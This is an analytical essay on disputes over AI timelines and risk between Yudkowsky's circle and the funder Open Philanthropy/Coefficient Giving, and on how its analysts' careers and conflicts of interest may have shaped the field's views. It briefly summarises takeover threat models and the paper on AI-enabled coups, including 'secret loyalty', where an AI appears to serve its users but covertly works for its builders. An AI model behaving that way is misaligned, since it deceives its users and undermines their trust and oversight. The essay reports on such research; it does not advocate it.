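| 2020 | Cotra | About 2050 | Transformative AI |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | 2060 | Transformative AI |
| 2022 | Cotra | 2040 | Transformative AI |

Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky had pushed back hard against 2050 but hardly ever against people who expected AI within a few years, so readers could reasonably infer a date. Karnofsky likewise found Yudkowsky's public statements vague and hard to interpret. He gave more credit to Kokotajlo, who had disagreed with him in specific terms and whom he now thought more correct. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and apparently overconfident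 prediction at each stage of his career, but acknowledges that he developed many of the original arguments about AI risk.

The evidence from 2026 mostly favours earlier dates for AGI. Using data from Epoch AI, Astral Codex Ten reports that AI developers' effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while the funder's models had assumed 3.6. Over five years, that is growth by a factor of about 140,000 instead of about 600. When an analyst put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 for AGI.

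Progress on long tasks has also been quick. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) measures the longest tasks that a system completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. By May 2026 the leading figure was at least 16 hours, or two working days, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In Cotra's terms, short horizons have not been enough for transformative AI, since systems that already exceed them have not transformed the economy. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess that AI would need to handle tasks lasting from a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement.

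*Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay on the same blog, reported that Cotra had given only a 10% chance by 2031. If an AI of the kind Yudkowsky feared exists by then, his even odds will have given it about five times the probability she did. If not, she will have given that outcome 90% against his 50%, a ratio of only 1.8. The comparison is rough, because he was betting on human extinction and she was forecasting an economic change. He could be right about when the technology arrives and wrong about what it does.

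Yudkowsky was also partly right, though not for the reason he gave. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first. Instead, the existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, without the kind of break Yudkowsky had described.

Her forecast could still prove accurate by its own definition, which requires a tenfold rise in economic growth. The forecaster Matthew Barnett still thought 2050 was a reasonable median date for that, though his own median was 2045. As of October 2026, it looks doubtful that her forecast has aged at least as well as Yudkowsky's on when powerful AI will arrive, but it still might on when AI will transform the economy.

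### The view from outside the field

Scholars outside the dispute have described AI safety as close to an intellectual monoculture. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote about this in a short 2023 editorial in *Science* that presents an argument but no data. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors examined the community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, so that the same people produce the knowledge, recruit newcomers and judge the results.

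A study of this kind can show how people come to share assumptions, but it can't establish how much of their agreement was due to the funder's money. How much they agreed also depends on how closely one looks. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about the risk by a factor of 17, which people in the field consider an enormous gap. A scholar mainly concerned with discrimination or workers' rights would see two people from the same circle arguing about the same scenario. If AI safety did crowd out other concerns, MIRI's ideas may have contributed to that.

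People close to the funder's research also disagreed on dates. In *AI Timelines*, a later written discussion, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

### Money, argument or machine learning

If Campos and Schiff are right that the field moved away from MIRI's pessimism after 2015, there are at least three possible reasons. Researchers may have moved toward views that attracted funding, found the newer arguments better, or changed their minds because deep learning worked.

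If money was the main cause, researchers should have moved towards the funder's views after receiving grants, and further than similar researchers who received none. Their anonymous answers should also have differed from what they said in public. Nobody in either thread offered such a comparison. Yudkowsky's best indirect evidence was the 2023 essay contest, where the winning essays argued for later dates or lower risk. But people with no reason to please the funder could be even more sceptical than its staff. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records in other subjects predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had assumed that somebody would spend $1 billion by the middle of the decade.

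Yudkowsky suspected that such forecasters could tell which way the funder would prefer them to disagree. Another commenter answered that forecasters leaning towards the funder would have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky conceded that the forecasters might simply be worse at forecasting AI than he had thought. Steinhardt, whose forecasting project the funder had paid for, reported that even forecasters who specialised in AI had underestimated progress. Much of the world outside the field expected slow progress, so the funder's money is not needed to explain why people inside it did too.

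If argument was the main cause, people should have changed their minds after reading a particular case, whoever paid them, and been able to say which step persuaded them. For example, Cotra's report moved Kokotajlo towards much earlier dates than hers, while Karnofsky has said that it lengthened his own timelines. It would be odd for them to move in opposite directions if they were just adopting the funder's answer. But Karnofsky helped run the funder, and Kokotajlo was already unusually interested in the subject, so neither is good evidence about the ordinary researcher.

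If deep learning changed people's views, the change should have come soon after striking results, among people with and without grants. MacAskill remembered a wave of alarm about timelines in 2017, after AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, when a couple of leading machine learning researchers in AI safety began to argue for five-year timelines. Expectations moved earlier again after ChatGPT, away from the date the funder had published. The technology therefore seems to have affected views on timelines more than the funder did. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he credits ChatGPT rather than any argument with breaking the deadlock.

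This explanation works less well for views about the danger, because progress in AI isn't direct evidence of whether people will be able to control a much more capable system. Shah still put the risk low by LessWrong's standards in 2025, and said there had been little evidence either way. Karnofsky said the upper end of his range had fallen from 90% to perhaps 50%. If the funder crowded out MIRI's views anywhere, it was most likely on this question, where events had done least to correct people's views and people had more reason to rely on others' judgment.

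Better records would help separate the explanations. Researchers could answer the same anonymous questions every year and name their funders. People who must keep a forecast private could publish its hash, a short code computed from the text, as one LessWrong reader wished they would. When they later revealed the forecast, anyone could check that they hadn't altered it. Coefficient Giving could release its staff's forecasts from before ChatGPT and its reasons for rejecting proposals. Those reasons would show whether applicants who shared MIRI's views did worse than equally qualified applicants who did not.

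## Whose research is it when analysts change employers?

Most of the analysts who wrote the funder's main reports on AI now work elsewhere. Davidson and Carlsmith left in 2025, and Cotra has joined METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Critics such as Yudkowsky treat the reports as the funder's research, which usually means work that people wrote while the funder employed them. That definition fits Cotra's 2020 forecast, which she wrote and revised as an employee. It fits less well when an analyst starts a paper at the funder and publishes it after leaving. A list of past employees also can't show whether analysts learned their views at the funder or already held them when hired.

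### Who moved, and when

Open Philanthropy's first AI specialists came from the circles that Karnofsky had spent years doubting. By 2016 Beckstead and Dewey, both formerly of FHI, and Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI, worked there, and all three gained some say over grants. Beckstead investigated the $3.75 million grant that MIRI received in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The hires brought in people who knew the earlier thinkers' arguments, but Open Philanthropy's staff continued to doubt MIRI's research agenda.

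Caleb Watney, a more recent recruit, co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology policy, in 2022, after working on innovation policy at other think tanks. In July 2026 he became the funder's first managing director of public policy, in charge of its work on US AI policy, its fund for economic growth and its government relations. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and is handing over the American part of his portfolio. Watney said he wanted to apply what the institute had learned across a wider set of policy organisations, so here a grantee's ideas are moving into the funder. But *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) describes the funder as an early supporter of the institute, and the funder admired the institute's work, so it may have hired Watney because it already agreed with him.

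Karnofsky's departure took longer. He helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). Carnegie now lists him as a former scholar. In January 2025 he joined the technical staff of Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. The company did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he updated his LinkedIn profile (*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, 2025). He works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

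Davidson went to Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, and Lukas Finnveden, who had also worked on the Worldview Investigations team's topics, went to Redwood Research. Carlsmith, who gave the dates of both moves in his farewell post, went to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that specifies how Claude should behave.

| Person | From | To | Date | Work in the new job |
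|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | FHI and Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy Project | 2015 | Grants on AI risk |
| Beckstead | FHI | Open Philanthropy Project | By 2016 | Grants, including MIRI's in 2017 |
| Muehlhauser | MIRI | Open Philanthropy Project | By 2016 | Research, later grants on AI governance |
| Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Carnegie Endowment | 29 April 2024 | Early warning signs of dangerous AI |
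| Karnofsky | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic | January 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Forethought | Early 2025 | Takeoff and AI-enabled coups |
| Finnveden | Open Philanthropy | Redwood Research | Summer 2025 | Research on AI, including deals with misaligned systems |
| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | Mid-November 2025 | Claude's character and specification |
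| Cotra | Coefficient Giving | METR | 2025 or later | Risks of losing control of AI |
| Watney | Institute for Progress | Coefficient Giving | July 2026 | Public policy |

The date of Cotra's move is the hardest to establish. Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra*, the funder's biography of her, still lists her as a senior adviser. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes her jobs at the funder in the past tense, including leading its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and working on strategy for its AI giving in 2025. METR's page uses the name Coefficient Giving, so METR wrote or updated it after the funder took that name in November 2025.

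The Worldview Investigations team did not survive these departures. Forethought's fundraising page, *Donate*, lists it with FHI among the defunct research groups that inspired Forethought. Kokotajlo is quoted there calling Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to both. Forethought also names Bostrom, Shulman, Yudkowsky and Christiano as people whose early work led to much of today's effort against AI risk. Forethought therefore traces its work to both the earlier thinkers and the funder.

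### The paper on AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group of people could use advanced AI to seize power. Davidson wrote it with Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and Forethought published it on 15 April 2025, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson*. In such a coup, AI systems obey the people seizing power, whereas in Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports on takeover they take power for themselves. One danger is a "secret loyalty", where an AI seems to serve all its users but actually works for whoever built it. Deliberate misuse is an old worry, covered in both Bostrom's 2003 paper and Karnofsky's 2016 list of risks.

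To decide whose research a paper is, a reader could ask who paid for it, where the idea arose, who employed the authors when it came out, who could edit or veto it, and who reviewed it. Most of these questions are easy to answer for Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, but the coups paper is harder to attribute. Open Philanthropy paid Carlsmith, employed him when the report came out and could have objected to it, although many of his premises were older.

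At least two organisations paid for the work. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of the analysts who worked on the idea there and continued to employ Finnveden until after publication. Forethought paid for work on the paper after Davidson arrived. Forethought's *About us* says its money comes from private individuals, but some of them may have come through Open Philanthropy. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, which sought $3.9 million, reports that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, had evaluated Forethought and was recommending it to donors in its network.

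The funder's main donors did not fill the gap. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's director wrote that Coefficient Giving remained excited about recommending it, but that the donors' foundation, Good Ventures, had decided the organization did not suit its preferences at the moment. He couldn't give the foundation's reasons. Moskovitz's money helped pay for the paper through salaries at Open Philanthropy, but it was not available for Forethought's planned follow-up work on coups. The funder's staff can thus value research that its main donors don't want to pay for.

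Carlsmith wrote that "much of the initial ideation occurred at Open Phil". He had led the team and had a reason to claim the work for it, but he made the claim in a footnote explaining that Forethought had published the paper. He didn't say who had done which part, and "much" allows for ideas that Hadshar contributed, or that Davidson had after he moved. Carlsmith described Finnveden's later work similarly, saying that Finnveden published some of his papers after joining Redwood but that most of the initial thinking had happened at Open Philanthropy.

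When the paper came out, Davidson and Hadshar were at Forethought and Finnveden was at Open Philanthropy, where he stayed until the summer. Davidson had moved to Forethought a few months earlier, and Hadshar had already written four pieces for it with him and MacAskill. The paper is therefore Forethought's if it is credited to the first author's employer, but Open Philanthropy's if having any author on the payroll is enough.

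Forethought had the clearest power to stop the paper, since it could have declined to publish it. Open Philanthropy may have been able to object to Finnveden's part in it, depending on his terms of employment, which outsiders rarely see. Informal terms can matter too. Carlsmith showed his farewell post to the communications staff of both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself.

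Open Philanthropy had published economists' reviews of Davidson's 2021 report on growth. Praise for the coups paper appears on Forethought's fundraising page, where Carlsmith wrote that he was especially excited about it. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, recommended Forethought's research on the subject. He works for Longview Philanthropy, which also recommends Forethought to donors. These people may be well qualified to judge, but people close to the authors are less likely than a hostile reader to find mistakes.

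Which answer matters depends on why someone is asking. Someone tracing the idea should look at where it arose, which on Carlsmith's account was largely the funder. Someone who suspects a donor of shaping the conclusions should look at payment and veto, which were split. Someone who finds an error in the paper should ask Forethought for a correction. Calling the paper "funder-authored" or "independent" would hide most of this. Measuring the funder's influence by what it published would also leave out some of the team's last work.

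### Ties the funder disclosed

Careers were only one tie between the funder and the organisations it supported. In March 2017, the Open Philanthropy Project recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. This $10 million a year was eight times the annual funding it would recommend for MIRI that October.

*OpenAI general support* (2017) recounts that OpenAI asked for money for safety research and Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked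 only on reducing risk.

The funder disclosed at the end of the grant page that Amodei and Christiano, two of its technical advisers, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties mattered for the reasoning as well as the money, because the funder relied "in large part" on its technical advisers' views when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the two companies best placed to combine leading AI research with work towards transformative AI. Few people in the field would have disputed that judgment, but readers needed to know about the ties to weigh the advice properly.

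The page also gives evidence about which way ideas passed. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasised distributing AI widely, and the funder disagreed because keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important. By the time of the 2017 grant, OpenAI had published statements closer to the funder's view, so the grant can't have caused that change, though conversations between people who shared a house might have helped. The page cites "Should AI Be Open?", an essay from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, so the funder knew of the community's writing on the question. The funder also offered to improve OpenAI's connections with FHI, so the grant gave the earlier thinkers another route into an AI company.

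The funder expected to learn from OpenAI too. One question it planned to review later was whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or the funder's own thinking. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to Mathews and Goldman. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic with other early employees.

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of this kind and removed most of the old ones, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It explained that some had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that it had kept a few that were already public or that readers needed to understand a grant. Decision-makers still considered the relationships before approving any grant.

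Under a later policy, Open Philanthropy asked staff who investigated grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and past employers who might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least yearly. Its legal staff then identified the conflicts that required action. This could protect grant decisions from bias, but it didn't help outsiders work out where the funder's opinions came from. Anyone can look up that Muehlhauser ran MIRI, but friendships and shared houses are much harder to find out about.

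### Karnofsky's reasons for leaving

Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, explained that he no longer did much grantmaking, although people still associated him with it. He wanted to get away from the power a funder has over people who might need its money. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less confusion about his role, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He remained on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being.

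Leaving did not remove Karnofsky's conflict of interest. A reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether he planned to do anything about it. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not intend to sell all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried voting rights that could affect how Anthropic was run, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she sold them, because he was married to the company's president. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that most of what he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. METR, which he had advised without pay, disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Moskovitz also had a tie to Anthropic, as an investor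 in one of its early funding rounds.

These ties make Karnofsky's influence hard to separate from the funder's. Open Philanthropy's announcement of his departure credited him with doing more than anyone else to establish its "culture, values, voice, and institutional views". The same year, the organisation wrote that it had no institutional view on AI. Both can be true if Karnofsky shaped how the funder chose causes and left its staff to disagree about forecasts. A comment under Karnofsky's post, evidently by Moskovitz since it refers to "Cari and I", thanks him for bringing up AI and farm animal welfare, causes that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. If they wouldn't have, the earlier thinkers reached the funder's donors mainly through Karnofsky.

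### Did the analysts bring their views or acquire them?

Staff moves out of Open Philanthropy look like a way for its views to spread. At Carnegie, Karnofsky expected to continue his previous year's work, designing and promoting a framework for AI risk. Developers would watch for early signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to having protections ready, or to pausing until they did. Nine months later he was working on Anthropic's version of such a framework.

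Davidson's research at Forethought also continued his work on takeoff at Open Philanthropy. In March 2025 he published a paper on whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion through software improvements alone. In March 2026 he and MacAskill published a paper on the importance of AI character, and Forethought advises companies on the documents that specify how an AI should behave. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on the same problem, so two former members of one team now work on it for different employers, though neither needed the other's influence to become interested in it. Forethought says its research has already affected AI companies' plans, but it makes this claim while asking for donations.

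The opposite reading is that the analysts already held these views and the funder just gave them jobs. Beckstead was arguing for work on existential risk in 2010, and Muehlhauser dates his pessimism about superintelligence to the same year. Before Cotra joined the funder in July 2016, she founded an effective altruism student group at Berkeley and taught a course on effective altruism. People like these would probably have worked on AI risk without the funder, though perhaps with less time or money.

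The evidence favours the view that many analysts were already concerned about AI when they joined Open Philanthropy but developed their forecasts there. Cotra's early projects at the funder included the value of new housing in expensive cities and the welfare of hens in cage-free barns. She developed and revised her dates for transformative AI while working there. Carlsmith is an even clearer case. Before he joined, he hoped to have the chance someday to work out what he thought about AI, and the funder gave him almost seven years to do it. His estimate of the danger doubled in that time. The evidence can't show how different these forecasts would have been if the analysts had worked elsewhere.

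Carlsmith has discussed how an employer might change his views. He wrote that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the beliefs of those around them, and that an AI company can be an echo chamber. He also worried that depending on a large salary or holding shares might make him reluctant to harm the company's business. He planned to stay in contact with people who disagreed with Anthropic and to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he didn't rule out moving towards his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn that they were right.

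Carlsmith saw his earlier writing as protection against absorbing his colleagues' beliefs at Anthropic, since he had formed and published many of his main views before joining an AI company. But if people absorb their colleagues' beliefs there, they also do so at Open Philanthropy, where he formed those views over years of working with people who already took AI risk seriously, in an organisation he admired. So although his published opinions probably didn't come from Anthropic, there is reason to suspect that Open Philanthropy influenced them.

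Unusually, he also published the terms on which he can write. Anthropic must approve anything public specifically about his work there, such as his work on Claude's specification. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He also keeps the company's communications staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. He acknowledged that social pressure could restrict him beyond these terms, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

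If Carlsmith had written something like the coups paper at Anthropic, these terms would probably have left the decision to him, because the subject is broader than his job. But it could be hard to tell whose decision it was if he wanted to discuss whether Anthropic's own AI might have secret loyalties. Contracts can also restrict people after they leave. Carlsmith criticised Anthropic's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements, which stopped former employees from criticising the company. He noted that the company had discontinued them and no longer enforced the old ones.

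Carlsmith accepted that his move to Anthropic would add to the concentration of safety researchers there, which he listed as a cause of group-think. Some readers found the decision hard to reconcile with the rest of his post, since he thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment. One wrote that the post read like a full justification for not taking the job. Another answered that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight than the critic did.

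The post at least records Carlsmith's starting views. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. If his published views later move towards the company's, readers will be able to see how far, but they will still have to work out whether evidence or his colleagues persuaded him.
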